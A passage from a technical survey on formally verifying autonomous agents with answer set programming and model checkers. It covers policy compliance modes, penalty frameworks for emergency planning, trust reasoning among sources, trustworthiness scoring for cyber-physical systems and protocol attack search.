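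The number of states grows 25-fold from the first row to the last, and the time to generate them grows 277-fold. In the largest case, the whole process takes more than seven hours with NuSMV, and about 94 per cent of that time is spent producing the model.

Yang and Holvoet offer a shortcut for finding errors. For the largest case, they checked each robot alone with all its deliveries, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in all eight combinations. These eleven checks took 25 minutes. An error in any of them shows that the full specification is faulty. If there are no errors, the full system may still have a fault, such as one that occurs only when one robot begins its second delivery while another is on its first.

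State explosion is also a reason to check robots while they run. The decision program Yang and Holvoet proposed in 2022 computes only the next state from current sensor data and tests whether it is safe, so the number of possible states doesn't matter. The program does not guarantee in advance that the robots will never reach a state with no safe decision.

### Running the agent's own code

AJPF, the model checker of Dennis and colleagues, checks an agent program without a separate model of it. It extends Java PathFinder, which systematically explores the executions of a Java program. Dennis and colleagues also provide the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages. AJPF runs such an interpreter on the agent program and follows every possible execution. Dennis and colleagues chose this design because encoding each agent language by hand for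 a model checker is tedious and invites errors.

Properties can refer to beliefs, goals and intentions as well as to time. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the example of the property that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. They point out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that checking it beforehand doesn't affect the agent's performance. This is true of agents written in Gwendolen, a language whose interpreter is built on these classes. An agent that normally runs in another interpreter needs an assurance that both interpreters behave alike, just as a translated program needs an assurance that the translation is faithful.

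The designer of an interpreter also decides when in the reasoning cycle the interpreter reports a new state to AJPF. If it reports only at the end of a cycle, a condition that is false for part of the cycle can go unnoticed.

Statements about an agent's mind are not out of reach for ASP. "The agent never intends to pay an invoice that it does not believe to be approved" needs one line in the invoice program:

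```
violation :- holds(next(pay),T), not holds(approved,T).
```

The solver finds a violation in three steps, "adopt, log, revoke", before any money has moved.

AJPF works close to the code, which makes it slower. Dennis and colleagues themselves called it relatively slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that SPIN verified in 65 seconds and AJPF in nine hours, and explain that AJPF explores the whole state space again for each property. Later work uses AJPF to produce models for SPIN and for Prism, a probabilistic checker. Prism was the fastest of the three in those tests, but the largest example had only 408 states.

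### ASP or a dedicated model checker

The usual argument for ASP is that it expresses defaults, exceptions and incomplete knowledge compactly. Suppose that an agent may pay any invoice unless something speaks against it:

```
payable(I)   :- invoice(I), not exception(I).
exception(I) :- disputed(I).
exception(I) :- duplicate(I).
```

In ASP, each new exception adds one line and leaves the rule for `payable` unchanged, but for a fixed list of invoices NuSMV can do nearly the same with named formulas. Both tools can also check every possibility for an unknown fact, ASP through a choice rule and NuSMV through an unconstrained variable. ASP has a clearer advantage when a definition refers to itself, as when trust passes along a chain of recommendations of any length. Two ASP rules cover all such chains, whereas a propositional formula has to list them explicitly. Another advantage of ASP is that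 agent languages often contain logic programs already. The belief rules in Dennis and colleagues' toolkit are in the style of Prolog, so many of them could go into an ASP program with little change.

Dedicated model checkers can check more kinds of properties than plain ASP. For example, "whatever has happened, the agent can still cancel the payment" is a simple formula in NuSMV's branching-time logic. Plain ASP searches for one run at a time, and a single run can't refute this property, because a refutation has to show a state from which no run leads to a cancellation. NuSMV's BDD engine also covers runs of every length without the engineer having to supply an invariant, and Storm computes probabilities.

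The most informative speed comparison on a deployed decision program did not include ASP. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet checked the program that a real drone uses to inspect electricity pylons. The program has 16 state variables with 221,184 combinations of values, and selects among 17 actions. They gave five model checkers 20 minutes for each property. The table gives the times in seconds for the two that succeeded.

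| Property | Alloy | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|
| The drone lands only in a landing zone | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| It never flies without permission | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| It reports problems to the operator | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| It eventually completes the inspection | 4.01 | 0.58 |

SPIN, ProB and TLC verified none of these. They list states one by one, and since the environment can change any variable at any time, there are nearly 49 billion possible pairs of successive states without added assumptions. NuSMV represents sets of states in compressed form. Alloy translates the problem into propositional logic and searches up to a fixed number of steps, here 50, so it could miss a longer counterexample.

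The drone has these properties only under certain assumptions. Dinh and Holvoet found them by running each check, studying the counterexample and adding an assumption that excluded it. One is that nobody withdraws the permission to start once it is given. The payment agent failed because of an event of this kind. Anyone who relies on the result has to make sure that operators cannot withdraw permission, or that the drone responds sensibly if they do.

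Alloy's times suggest that an ASP solver could also handle the drone program, since both kinds of solver use similar search methods, but don't prove it. Heljanko and Niemelä compared ASP directly with NuSMV, but on Petri nets, not agent programs. No published test seems to compare an ASP solver with a dedicated model checker on the same agent program. TU Clausthal's summary of the AgentSpeak translation gives no running times.

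The warehouse robots would be a good test for an ASP solver. Most of the seven hours went into listing states, which the solver wouldn't have to do because it searches from the rules. But it would need a copy of the rules for every time step, and three robots making three deliveries each would take many steps.

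## Checking that an agent keeps to permissions and obligations

A specification of what an agent can do does not determine what it is allowed to do. Organisations usually write permissions and duties in a separate policy, which they may change without changing the agent. In *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, Gelfond and Lobo (2008) designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) for such policies. They define the meaning of an AOPL policy by translating it into ASP, so a solver can decide whether an action complies with the policy.

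AOPL has authorizations, which permit or forbid an action, and obligations, which require the agent to perform an action or refrain from it. With a minus sign for "not", a policy for the payment agent might contain these statements:

```
permitted(pay)   if approved
-permitted(pay)  if frozen
obl(-approve)    if supplier_blocked
d1: normally -permitted(pay)
d2: normally permitted(pay) if small_amount
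prefer(d2,d1)
```

The first three rules are strict, which means they have no exceptions. The rules with "normally" are defaults. A default gives way to a strict rule with the opposite conclusion, and to any default that the policy prefers to it. In the translation, a strict rule becomes an ordinary ASP rule, and the default d1 becomes

```
-permitted(pay) :- not ab(d1), not permitted(pay).
```

The atom `ab(d1)` marks an exception to d1. The preference becomes the rule `ab(d1) :- small_amount.`, so d1 does not apply when d2's condition is true.

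These rules don't prevent any action, so a run in which the agent pays without permission is still an answer set. It contains the fact `-permitted(pay)` for that moment, which makes it possible to search for violations.

### Consistent and categorical policies

To evaluate a policy in a state, one adds the facts of that state to the translated policy. The policy is consistent if the resulting program has an answer set for every state, and categorical if it has exactly one for every state. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan 2023) illustrates the difference with an example from Gelfond and Lobo, in which a military officer may not command a mission that he or she authorized, but a colonel may. When a colonel has authorized a mission, the first rule forbids the colonel to command it and the second permits it.

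| Form of the two rules | Answer sets | May the colonel command the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 | The policy contradicts itself |
| Both defaults | 2 | Yes in one, no in the other |
| Both defaults, with the colonel's rule preferred | 1 | Yes |

Gelfond and Lobo choose the last version because they see contradictory statements as naturally defaults. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer who may know less about the domain than the policy's author.

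### Strong and weak compliance

A program entails a fact if the fact is in all its answer sets. An action is strongly compliant in a state if the policy entails that it is permitted, and non-compliant if the policy entails that it is not permitted. It is weakly compliant if the policy does not entail that it is not permitted. If the policy is consistent, every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant.

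Take only the first two rules of the policy above, in a state where the payment is not approved and the account is not frozen:

```
permitted(pay)  :- approved.
-permitted(pay) :- frozen.
-approved.  -frozen.
```

The only answer set is {`-approved`, `-frozen`}. The constraint `:- permitted(pay).` tests for strong compliance, since adding it would leave no answer set if the policy entailed the permission. The answer set remains, so paying is not strongly compliant. It also remains with the constraint `:- -permitted(pay).` instead, so paying is weakly compliant.

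So the unapproved payment in the original agent's four-step run does not break the policy. "The agent may pay if the payment is approved" does not forbid unapproved payments, although its author probably meant it to. Adding the default d1 makes such payments non-compliant.

The policy is also inconsistent when the payment is approved and the account is frozen, because the two strict rules then contradict each other and there is no answer set. Every fact is then trivially in "all" answer sets, so paying counts as both strongly compliant and non-compliant. An engineer who tests only for strong compliance would conclude that the agent may pay from a frozen account. Engineers should therefore check that a policy is consistent before testing what complies with it.

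The definitions also differ on how to judge several actions performed at once. In Inclezan's version, the combination is non-compliant only if the policy forbids every action in it. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, count it as non-compliant if the policy forbids any of them. If an agent makes a permitted payment and simultaneously deletes a log that it must keep, this is non-compliant only under Meyer and Inclezan's version, which is therefore the better choice for a safety proof.

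An agent complies with its obligations if it performs every action that the policy requires in the current state and none that the policy requires it to avoid. There is no weak form of compliance for obligations.

### Finding the faulty statements

When a policy contradicts itself, the direct translation has no answer set, so the solver's output gives no hint of which statements clash. Inclezan solves this by treating the rules of the policy as objects, which an ASP program can reason about. Each rule gets a name, and facts record its type, its conclusion, its conditions and the sentence it came from:

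```
rule(r1).  type(r1,strict).
head(r1,permitted(pay)).       mbr(b(r1),approved).
text(r1,"The agent may pay if the payment is approved.").

rule(r2).  type(r2,strict).
head(r2,neg(permitted(pay))).  mbr(b(r2),frozen).
text(r2,"The agent must not pay from a frozen account.").
```

A fixed set of ASP rules, the same for every policy, works out which policy rules apply in a state and derives `holds(r1)`, `holds(permitted(pay))` and so on. To the solver, `permitted(pay)` and `neg(permitted(pay))` are now just two different terms, so both can hold in one answer set. A further rule, slightly shortened here, reports the clash:

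```
inconsistency(E,R1,R2) :- holds(R1), head(R1,permitted(E)),
                          holds(R2), head(R2,neg(permitted(E))).
```

For an approved payment from a frozen account, the answer set contains `inconsistency(pay,r1,r2)`, so the program can show the policy's author which two sentences conflict. Inclezan states that the answer sets of the two translations correspond one to one. That can only be true of consistent policies, since in this example the new translation has an answer set and the direct translation has none.

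Similar rules find other faults:

- A policy has a gap if it neither permits nor forbids an action. The explanation is either that no rule mentions the action or that certain conditions of the existing rules are false.
- It is ambiguous if two defaults with opposite conclusions apply and nothing settles which one wins.
- It makes compliance impossible if it requires the agent both to perform an action and to refrain from it.

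Permissions and obligations can also clash, because AOPL does not assume that a required action is permitted. Inclezan ranks these clashes by urgency. An obligation to do something forbidden is the most urgent, followed by an obligation to refrain from something permitted, and then by an obligation to do something that is neither permitted nor forbidden.

These checks concern one action in one state, and Inclezan reports no tests of them. An engineer could extend them to all states with the method used for induction, by letting the solver choose the state:

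```
1 { holds(F); holds(neg(F)) } 1 :- fluent(F).
found :- inconsistency(E,R1,R2).
:- not found.
```

If this program has no answer set, no state makes the authorizations contradictory. Any answer set describes a state that does, though the agent may never reach it. The search works because the conditions of policy rules refer only to the state, a restriction Inclezan imposes to keep explanations simple.

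Checking one action at a time can miss a conflict between two duties. Suppose the policy requires the agent to pay on the due date and to revoke approval when a supplier is blocked. If both duties fall in the same step, an agent that performs one action per step cannot fulfil both, even though no single action is both required and forbidden.

### Agents that plan under a policy

Meyer and Inclezan's architecture, APIA, is for agents that form intentions, follow plans and replan when something unexpected happens. In the architecture they built on, an agent could only ignore a policy or treat every forbidden action as impossible. They wanted a range of attitudes that a human controller can choose from. The modes for authorizations differ in when the agent may take actions that the policy leaves open or forbids:

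| Mode | Actions the policy leaves open | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | Only if necessary | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
| Best effort | Only if necessary | Only if necessary |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | Only if necessary |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

Meyer and Inclezan implement the modes with fluents that record whether a plan is still strongly or weakly compliant. Once such a fluent becomes false, it remains false, like the fluent `violated` in the induction proof. Special "ignore" actions cancel this effect for one step, and the solver uses as few of them as possible in the "only if necessary" modes.

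Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes with four examples in which an agent called Alice crosses an office to greet Bob. In one, the policy permits greeting Bob if he is not busy or if Alice has knocked. Alice sets off with a strongly compliant plan and finds on the way that Bob has started working. In utilitarian mode she greets him anyway, and in paranoid mode she makes a new plan that includes knocking. In another example, Bob is also Alice's supervisor, and the policy forbids interrupting him. In paranoid mode Alice then waits until the situation changes, while in best-effort mode she greets him. Meyer and Inclezan report no measurements.

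The architecture treats all past actions as compliant so that an agent that once had to break a rule can still try to comply afterwards. A "compliant" result therefore covers only the rest of the plan, and an auditor judging the whole run has to evaluate the earlier steps separately.

*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) uses three modes that Harders and Inclezan proposed in 2023. In Safe mode the agent prefers explicitly permitted actions, and in Normal mode it prefers short plans. Both modes exclude policy violations. In Risky mode the agent ignores the policy and takes the shortest plan. The test domain is a mine with nine locations, where a robot must collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In Safe mode the robot must also keep to low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it must avoid high-risk ones.

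In one scenario, the Safe plan has 14 actions, the Normal plan 12 and the Risky plan 7. A controller can change the mode during the run. The robot then makes a new plan from that point, and earlier actions count under the mode that was in force when the robot took them. Switching from Safe to Normal and later to Risky gives a plan of 10 actions.

In another scenario, planning took 1.7 seconds in Safe mode, 1.4 in Normal and 0.2 in Risky. Each change of mode requires another call to the solver, so a switch from Safe to Normal took 2.6 seconds in total. In 14 scenarios with rooms and locked doors, planning took about 7 to 10 seconds with a single mode and 13 to 16 with one change of mode. Six people who tried the graphical interface gave it average ratings between 3.6 and 5 out of 5 on eight questions, but these ratings don't measure the agent's compliance.

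### A compliant plan and the absence of violating plans

An agent that has a compliant plan does not necessarily always comply. An engineer can check both claims with the same policy rules, here added to the original payment program:

```
permitted(pay,T)  :- step(T), holds(approved,T).
-permitted(pay,T) :- step(T), not permitted(pay,T).
violation :- occurs(A,T), -permitted(A,T).
```

To find a compliant plan, we add `:- violation.` and the goal `:- not holds(paid,n).`. With three steps, the solver returns "approve, queue, pay". With `:- not violation.` instead, the solver searches for violations, as described earlier, and with four steps it again returns "approve, queue, revoke, pay". Obligations need one more rule, which derives a violation when `obl(A,T)` is true and the agent does not perform A at time T.

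The query assumes a categorical policy. If the policy is ambiguous, the solver can pick an answer set in which an action is forbidden and report a violation, even though the policy does not entail the prohibition. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) also assume categorical policies in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, and regard ambiguity as a sign of a design flaw.

An agent in Safe or Normal mode still needs such a search. Its planner excludes every plan that would break the policy in the states it predicts, but those states may not occur, as when Bob started working after Alice had set off. A proof about what the agent does has to include such events as possible steps and describe how quickly the agent notices them and replans.

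### Emergencies and penalties

Sometimes breaking a rule is safer than keeping it. A rescue vehicle may have to exceed the speed limit, and a robot may have to enter a contaminated room to reach an injured person. If the policy's writer foresees such a case, adding an exception is enough. One of the test domains that Tummala and Inclezan use has a default rule against entering a burning room and a rule that allows it with protective equipment, so an agent that enters with the equipment does not violate the policy.

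Nobody can foresee every emergency, however, and an agent that treats all rules as absolute may have no plan left. Risky mode avoids this by ignoring all the rules, so it treats driving slightly too fast the same as driving into a crossing full of pedestrians. *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023) proposed penalties to distinguish such cases. Tummala and Inclezan developed the proposal into an extension of AOPL, with a program that translates the extended language into ASP. A statement such as `penalty(r6(L),3)` assigns three points to breaking rule 6 at location L. The agent incurs these points at every step where the rule applies and the agent breaks it, and the answer set lists which rules it broke and when.

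The main test domain is a small town with 14 locations and 11 policy rules about speed limits, traffic lights, school buses and pedestrians. The solver minimises travel time and penalty points, putting time first in an emergency and penalties first otherwise. On one trip, the non-emergency plan takes 67 units of time and incurs no penalty, while the emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign and speeding on all four roads.

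The priorities are absolute. In emergency mode, a plan that saves one unit of time beats any other plan, however many penalty points it costs. Tummala and Inclezan suggest 50 points for breaking the rules that protect pedestrians and children at school buses, but no number of points could protect them in this mode. The protection comes from a constraint that eliminates every plan with such a penalty:

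```
:- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

With this constraint, the emergency vehicle stops for pedestrians. But if every available plan would harm someone, the program has no answer set, so the vehicle has no plan. For such dilemmas, Tummala and Inclezan propose replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise harmful actions before anything else. The agent can then always choose a plan, but it is no longer guaranteed to obey these rules.

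The penalties also have to be fine-grained enough to distinguish between the choices that matter. In one emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the end of a road with a 25 mph limit. The vehicle drives towards them at 85 mph and then stops. Driving at 65 mph would have taken the same time and incurred the same penalty, because every speed above 55 mph takes five units of time on any road and exceeding the limit by 20 mph or more always adds three penalty points. The model therefore ranks the two speeds equally, and it doesn't represent the danger of braking from 85 mph.

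Tummala and Inclezan compared their system with the 2023 framework by Harders and Inclezan. In the domain with rooms and doors, every plan took less than half a second, against two to four seconds for the older system. In the traffic domain the new system was slower, because it also has to optimise the speed on every road:

| Traffic scenarios | Speeds to choose from | Penalties | Penalties, improved version | 2023 framework |
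|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6 | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| 11–13 | 11 | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

The improved version skips policy rules about actions that are physically impossible at a given step. The older framework counts only the actions in a plan, so its plans sometimes had the vehicle drive at 5 mph where the limit was 25. In six of the thirteen emergency scenarios, the older framework's plans were shorter than the improved version's because its vehicle did not stop for people.

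Several optimal plans can have the same time and penalty, so finding one that keeps a rule does not prove that they all do. To check them all for one trip, an engineer can compute the optimal time and penalty, fix these values as constraints, and search for a plan that breaks the rule. Checking all trips at once requires quantifiers over optimal answer sets.

The result also depends on who declares an emergency. In Tummala and Inclezan's system, the controller adds the fact `emergency` to the program. A proof for non-emergency mode does not cover an agent whose controller has added this fact by mistake, so a rule that must hold in both modes needs a check in both.

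### Explaining a decision by its alternatives

Penalties can also help explain why an agent did something. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) forbid the decision being explained, solve the program again and report which rules the new solution breaks. They test this on a hospital agent that assigns nurses to shifts under 20 policies. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds five plus one for each missing nurse.

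A user can ask, for example, why a nurse called Zelda had 3 February off. The program adds a constraint against giving her that day off, and the best remaining schedule breaks the rule that her days off should start on a Saturday. The explanation includes that rule and the claim that without this day off "all possible schedules would violate policies". The claim is correct if the solver has finished its search, because the best remaining schedule incurs a penalty and so every other remaining schedule does too, though perhaps for breaking a different rule.

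Another question is why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. The solver had not finished after five seconds, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule it had found. In this schedule another nurse, Yanni, works a night shift against her preference. The program's explanation is again that all possible schedules would violate policies, with a note that other schedules might violate different ones. But an unfinished search cannot rule out a schedule that violates none. To justify the claim, the program could require the day shift for Howard, forbid all penalties and search for any schedule. If there is no answer set, this proves the claim. If this search also runs out of time, the program should report only that it found no schedule without a violation.

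Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said the explanation about Zelda made sense straight away, and nine said the same about Howard's. Three wanted more information about Zelda's case and five about Howard's. One asked for all the reasons behind the decision instead of the note. The survey measured whether people understood the explanations, and an explanation can be easy to understand even when it contains claims the solver has not established.

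## Proving statements about trust

A policy may require the payment agent to act only on messages from trusted senders. Before checking this, an engineer has to define what makes a sender trusted, and "trust" has at least four meanings in research that uses ASP. It can mean relying on one source over another when they disagree, or accepting a particular claim as true. It can also mean confidence that a machine's parts work as designed or, in an encrypted exchange, being sure who is at the other end.

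### Three senders

Suppose the agent receives messages from Alice, Bob and Carol. It has information that Alice is trusted and Bob is untrusted, and no information about Carol. Two policies for accepting messages sound almost the same:

```
sender(alice).  sender(bob).  sender(carol).
trusted(alice).  -trusted(bob).

lenient(S) :- sender(S), not -trusted(S).  % unless known to be untrusted
strict(S)  :- sender(S), trusted(S).       % only if known to be trusted
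```

The lenient policy admits Alice and Carol, and the strict policy admits Alice alone. Three more lines make the solver search for a sender whom the policies treat differently:

```
differ(S) :- lenient(S), not strict(S).
found :- differ(S).
:- not found.
```

The solver returns an answer set with `differ(carol)`. If the engineer swaps `lenient` and `strict` in the first of these lines, there is no answer set, because no answer set can contain both `trusted(S)` and `-trusted(S)`. To check this for any information about the three senders, one can replace the two facts about trust with a choice:

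```
{ trusted(S); -trusted(S) } 1 :- sender(S).
```

Each sender can now be trusted, untrusted or unknown, which gives 27 combinations. The original query has 19 answer sets, one for each combination with at least one unknown sender. The swapped query still has none, so the strict policy never admits anyone the lenient policy refuses.

The result of a safety check depends on how the engineer defines a violation. Both policies ensure that the agent never accepts a message from a sender known to be untrusted, but only the strict policy ensures that it never accepts one from a sender not known to be trusted. The difference matters if senders can easily change their names, because Bob could open a new account whose trustworthiness is unknown, like Carol's. The strict policy would reject his messages, but also those of every honest newcomer. If the list of trusted senders is complete, adding the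 rule `-trusted(S) :- sender(S), not trusted(S).` makes Carol untrusted, and the two policies accept the same messages.

### Which source to believe

An agent has to decide what to believe when its sources contradict each other. *T-LAIMA* (De Vos, Cliffe and colleagues, 2005) presents a platform, written in an extension of ASP, for agents that take the reliability of their sources into account. *ASTREA* (Watson and De Vos, 2011) later described a method for resolving the contradictions, in which each agent assigns a trust level to every source and to itself.

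ASTREA uses CR-Prolog, an extension of ASP with consistency-restoring rules. The solver applies these rules only if the program would otherwise have no answer set, and it applies no more of them than it needs. In the paper's running example, agent0 knows that Tweety is a bird and assumes that birds fly unless they are abnormal. Then agent1 replies to a question, numbered 4, that Tweety cannot fly and that another bird, Sally, can. In the translation, each fact in the reply holds unless agent0 disbelieves the reply. For Tweety the rule is

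```
-fly(tweety) :- not disbelieved(4,agent1).
```

The rule for Sally has the same form. A consistency-restoring rule, marked by the sign `+-`, allows agent0 to disbelieve the reply if necessary:

```
r(4,agent1): disbelieved(4,agent1) +- .
```

Without such rules, the program would derive both that Tweety can fly and that it cannot. The solver can restore consistency by disbelieving agent1 or giving up agent0's assumption that Tweety is a normal bird. If it disbelieves agent1, it also discards the information about Sally, because ASTREA accepts or rejects each reply as a whole.

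Watson and De Vos offer four strategies for choosing between such repairs. Suppose that agent2 says Tweety can fly, and that agent0 assigns a trust level of 3 to agent1, 2 to itself and 1 to agent2.

| Strategy | agent1 says that Tweety cannot fly | agent1 adds that Tweety is a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Either answer | Either answer |
| Disbelieve the least trusted first | Cannot fly | Cannot fly |
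| Majority | Can fly | Either answer |
| Majority weighted by trust level | Either answer | Cannot fly |

In the weighted vote, agent1's three votes first tie with the combined three of agent0 and agent2. The news that Tweety is a penguin breaks the tie because agent0 already knows that penguins are an exception. Agent0 can accept the reply without giving up any of its beliefs, so only agent2's single vote remains on the other side.

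An engineer might want to prove that the payment agent believes the bank whenever the bank contradicts a less trusted supplier. The usual way to search for a counterexample, adding a constraint that requires one, can produce a false counterexample here. In the left column of the table, an agent that disbelieves its least trusted sources first never concludes that Tweety can fly. If the engineer adds `:- not fly(tweety).` to look for a case in which it does, the solver has to find a repair that also satisfies this constraint, and disbelieving agent1 is one. It therefore returns an answer set in which Tweety flies, which the original program does not have. The engineer should instead leave the program unchanged, compute its answer sets for each combination of replies, and check them for violations.

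The strategies matter only when information conflicts. If nothing contradicts a claim, the agent accepts it even from its least trusted source, much as the lenient policy admits Carol. A payment agent built this way would accept a new account number from anyone if no other source mentioned the account. Under the majority strategy, an attacker who controls several sources can also outvote an honest one.

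Watson and De Vos aim for rational beliefs, which may still be false. They argue that if a mathematics professor and a first-year student give different answers to a problem, it is rational to believe the professor, even though the professor could be wrong.

### Whether a claim is true

An agent can compare what sources claim with what it observes, instead of ranking the sources. *Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) gives the observing agent dated observations, strict rules, defaults and preferences between defaults. An observation stays in force until a newer one contradicts it. If two defaults support opposite conclusions and neither is preferred, the program draws neither conclusion.

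In their example, John says that his family is poor. The observer later learns that he attends an expensive college, whose students normally come from rich families. Later still, the observer learns that he has a scholarship for financial hardship, which normally indicates a poor family. The table shows the status of John's claim at each time.

| Time | New observation | Strict test | Strict test, preferring the scholarship default | Lenient test |
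|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| 1 | Expensive college | False | False | False |
| 2 | Scholarship | Unknown | True | True |

A claim counts as true under the strict test only if it holds in every answer set, and under the lenient test if no answer set contains its opposite. At time 0 there is no evidence about John's family, so his claim has the same status as Carol's.

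To prove that the claim is true at time 2, Son and colleagues call the solver twice. The first call adds the constraint

```
:- not false(poor,2), not unknown(poor,2).
```

This leaves only answer sets in which the claim is false or unknown, so there should be none. The second call adds `:- not true(poor,2).` instead and should find an answer set, which would show that the program is not contradictory.

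The same method can expose a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker secretly intercepts and alters the messages between two parties. Son and colleagues describe a controller that switches off a motor when a sensor reports overheating. An attacker replaces every reading with "not overheating" but does not tamper with a thermostat near the motor, which sounds an alarm when the room is hotter than 90 °F. When the alarm sounds, the observer first assumes that the room is hot and has no reason to doubt the sensor. The paper classifies the reading as true at this point, which is correct under the lenient test, but the reading is unknown under the strict test. Then the observer learns that it is winter, when rooms are normally not hot. An alarm in a room that is not hot normally means that the motor is overheating, so the program now classifies the sensor's reading as false.

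Son and colleagues define a denial as a set of observations that would refute a claim. After the alarm, "it is winter" is a minimal denial of the sensor's reading. An engineer could compute denials in advance to find which independent measurements would reveal a false reading. The method detects this attack only because the attacker overlooked the thermostat. A second heat source in the room could cause a false alarm.

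A false claim is not necessarily a lie, because a broken sensor and an attacker can produce the same reading, and the program gives the same verdict for both. The program also evaluates a claim at the current time, not when someone made it, so if a supplier truthfully says that an item is in stock and then sells it, the claim becomes false.

This matters when the verdicts feed into a reputation, as Son and colleagues propose. They suggest that an observer might require 99 per cent of an agent's statements to be truthful before calling its reputation excellent, or 70 per cent for a salesman. With NT true statements, NF false ones and a threshold of y per cent, their rule contains the condition

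```
NT*100 >= NF*y
```

An agent with 50 true and 50 false statements satisfies this condition for y = 99, since 5,000 is more than 4,950. A solver would therefore correctly prove that the agent's reputation is "excellent", although half of its statements are false. The condition compares true statements with false ones, but it should compare them with all statements: `NT*100 >= (NT+NF)*y`.

### Whether a machine satisfies its requirements

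The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a framework for cyber-physical systems, such as lifts and cars, in which computers control physical equipment. It defines trustworthiness as the demonstrable likelihood that a system performs as designed under any set of conditions. The framework divides trustworthiness into concerns such as safety, security and privacy, and divides these into sub-concerns. Properties of the system, such as encryption of its data, address individual concerns. *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues, 2018) turns this structure into a logical condition, under which a system satisfies a concern if it satisfies all of that concern's sub-concerns and has all the properties that address the concern.

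A few ASP rules, adapted here from Nguyen, Son and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems Using Ontology-Based Representation and ASP*, compute this at every time step:

```
-h(sat(C),T) :- addBy(C,P), -h(P,T).
-h(sat(C),T) :- subCo(C,D), -h(sat(D),T).
h(sat(C),T)  :- concern(C), step(T), not -h(sat(C),T).
```

The first rule applies when a property P is missing, and the second when a sub-concern D is unsatisfied. Under the third rule, a system satisfies a concern unless the program can show that it doesn't. This rule is lenient in the same way as the policy that admits Carol. If an engineer enters the concern "privacy" but forgets to list any properties for it, the program reports that the system satisfies it.

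A proof of trustworthiness must show that the system satisfies it throughout every run of n steps. A counterexample is a run in which `-h(sat(trustworthiness),T)` holds at some time T. *Specifying and Reasoning about CPS* (Nguyen, Bundas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail. It is weakly noncompliant if some sequence of at most n actions leaves a concern unsatisfied, and strongly noncompliant if every such sequence does. A safety proof has to rule out weak noncompliance, because ruling out strong noncompliance shows only that some sequence leaves no concern unsatisfied. The engineer also has to choose which actions to include. The lift model in the earlier paper has an action that can switch off any property, so a single step can violate a concern.

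That model also illustrates a query about the weakest component. The lift has five components and is missing two properties: speed control and detection of more than 11 passengers. For each component, Nguyen and colleagues count the concerns its working properties address, subtract those its missing properties address, and rank the components by the result.

| Component | Working properties | Missing properties | Score |
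|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Pulley | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Control panel | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Receiver | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Sensor and camera | 13 | 3 | 10 |

The pulley ranks above the control panel because it has more working properties, even though it has a missing property and the control panel has none. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their program computes these scores correctly, but this does not make the scores a good measure of trustworthiness.

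The 2022 paper replaces the difference with a ratio, which also has a problem because it counts only properties that are currently true. Suppose a concern needs one property from component X and one from component Y, and X's property fails. The system no longer satisfies the concern, and this counts against Y, whose property is still true, but not against X. Both components have a ratio of zero, and the tie-breaking rule then ranks X above Y, even though X's property is the one that failed.

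A further query searches for a repair plan, which the papers call a mitigation strategy, with a constraint such as `:- not h(sat(safety),n).` as the goal. Nguyen and colleagues find four two-action plans for the lift. Each switches on passenger detection and either switches on speed control or installs a patch for it. If these actions succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, the plans that switch on speed control work with probability 0.56 and those that install the patch with probability 0.24. A plan that works in the model may fail in reality, because the model lets an operator switch on any missing property, even if the sensor behind it is broken. Each query took about two seconds for both the lift and a car's lane-keeping system.

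In the 2022 version of the lane-keeping example, an attack disables the basic operating mode that the camera and the processor use. The best plans switch both to advanced mode. These plans score 0.8 for the "likelihood of satisfaction" of data integrity, but only 0.0662 for trustworthiness as a whole. The program computes, for each concern, the share of helpful properties that are true, and multiplies these shares down the tree. A framework with more concerns can therefore produce a lower score for the same car. The scores don't estimate how often the system will work, and estimating the likelihood in NIST's definition would require data on how often the components fail.

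### Attacks as answer sets

Two agents, A and B, that communicate over an open network need to know that they are talking to each other. The Needham–Schroeder protocol tries to ensure this with three encrypted messages. A sends B its name and a new random number in a message only B can decrypt. B returns A's number and a random number of its own in a message only A can decrypt. Finally, A sends B's number back.

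Delgrande, Grote and Hunter, in *A General Approach to the Verification of Cryptographic Protocols*, describe such protocols in ASP so that each answer set is a sequence of messages. One part of the program covers sending and receiving, another the particular protocol, and a third an intruder. The intruder can intercept any message, forward it and fake the sender's name, but can decrypt only messages for which it has the key. The query then takes two rules:

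```
attack :- believes(A,authenticated(A,B),T),
          not authenticated(A,B,T).
:- not attack.
```

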